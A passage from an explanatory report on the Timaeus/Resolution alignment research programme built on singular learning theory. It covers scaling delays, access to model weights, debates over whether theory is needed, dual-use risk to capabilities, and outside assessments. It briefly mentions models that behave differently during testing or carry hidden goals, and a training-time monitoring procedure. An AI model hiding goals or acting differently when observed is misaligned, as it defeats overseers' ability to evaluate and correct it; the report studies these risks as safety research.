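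Timaeus has made progress in scaling, but more slowly than it planned. It planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. It also aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The 27-billion-parameter reward model came in September 2026, and Wang and colleagues did not compute susceptibilities on it.

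Access is a related problem, because estimating susceptibilities requires a model's weights and suitable training data, which companies seldom release for their best systems. Resolution expects that laboratories may refuse to share frontier models with outside groups that lack strong security, and gives this as one reason for building a large organisation. Joining a laboratory would have given it access, but Resolution chose independence, partly so that it could warn others if it found only obstacles to alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* also lists evidence of why alignment is hard as a possible result of its work.

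### Whether theory is necessary, and whether it is safe

One objection is that developers don't need a theory at all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that machine learning has advanced with almost no theoretical understanding of how structure relates to generalisation. They reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers first improved it by tinkering, but accidents became a serious problem as pressures and temperatures rose, and making the engines safe required a deeper understanding of thermodynamics.

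The analogy makes it plausible that advanced AI will need some theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one or that it will be ready in time. Empirical methods can also improve with experience, as the Claude 4 episode suggests. They are least reassuring when a first failure would be catastrophic or when a model behaves differently during testing. A theory that could predict behaviour in advance would be very useful in those cases.

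The opposite worry is that the necessary understanding is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute this view to Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy. They reply that sparse autoencoders have found meaningful features in language models, but admit that the level of understanding needed for safety may still be unattainable. Finding some meaningful features also falls far short of ruling out a hidden goal.

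If the research succeeds, it could speed up capabilities as well as alignment. Developers use many of the same methods for both, and they can apply a technique for choosing data to whichever ability they want. The experiments already include small examples. Wang and Murfet made induction heads form earlier, and Hitchcock and colleagues made a transformer learn sooner to produce connected paths. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a dual-use review of whether the results could also cause harm.

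This risk grows as the methods improve. Current methods take a lot of compute and haven't produced a general gain. For example, the induction models did worse than the unmodified model on the original data. An accurate method for choosing training data that needed little compute would be much more useful for alignment, but developers would also want it for improving capabilities.

### Outside assessments and use by laboratories

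Few outsiders have assessed the programme in detail. Barez and colleagues classify developmental interpretability as a field that mainly aims to explain learning, unlike a neighbouring field that aims to forecast and control it. This describes the original 2023 programme better than it describes patterning. They also set out a procedure for intervening during training, in which developers monitor a quantity, define its acceptable range, act when it leaves that range and then retest the model. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale, with or without singular learning theory.

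On *The Cognitive Revolution*, Labenz is more enthusiastic but calls the work "still pretty early". He compares its maturity to that of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper that extracted interpretable features from a very small language model. He was a friendly interviewer, and he made this judgement before the reward-model experiment.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the new organisation, then called Sequent, in *Import AI 461* in June 2026. He thinks better alignment techniques are needed before AI systems start building large parts of their own successors, and that groups like this one improve the chances of finding them. He repeats the idea of using learning theory to find what can be adjusted in training, but doesn't assess the evidence for the theory.

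No frontier laboratory is known to have used LLCs, susceptibilities or patterning on a model it has released, although companies don't publish everything they do. Resolution wrote in June 2026 that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. It called the challenges of doing so within two or three years immense.
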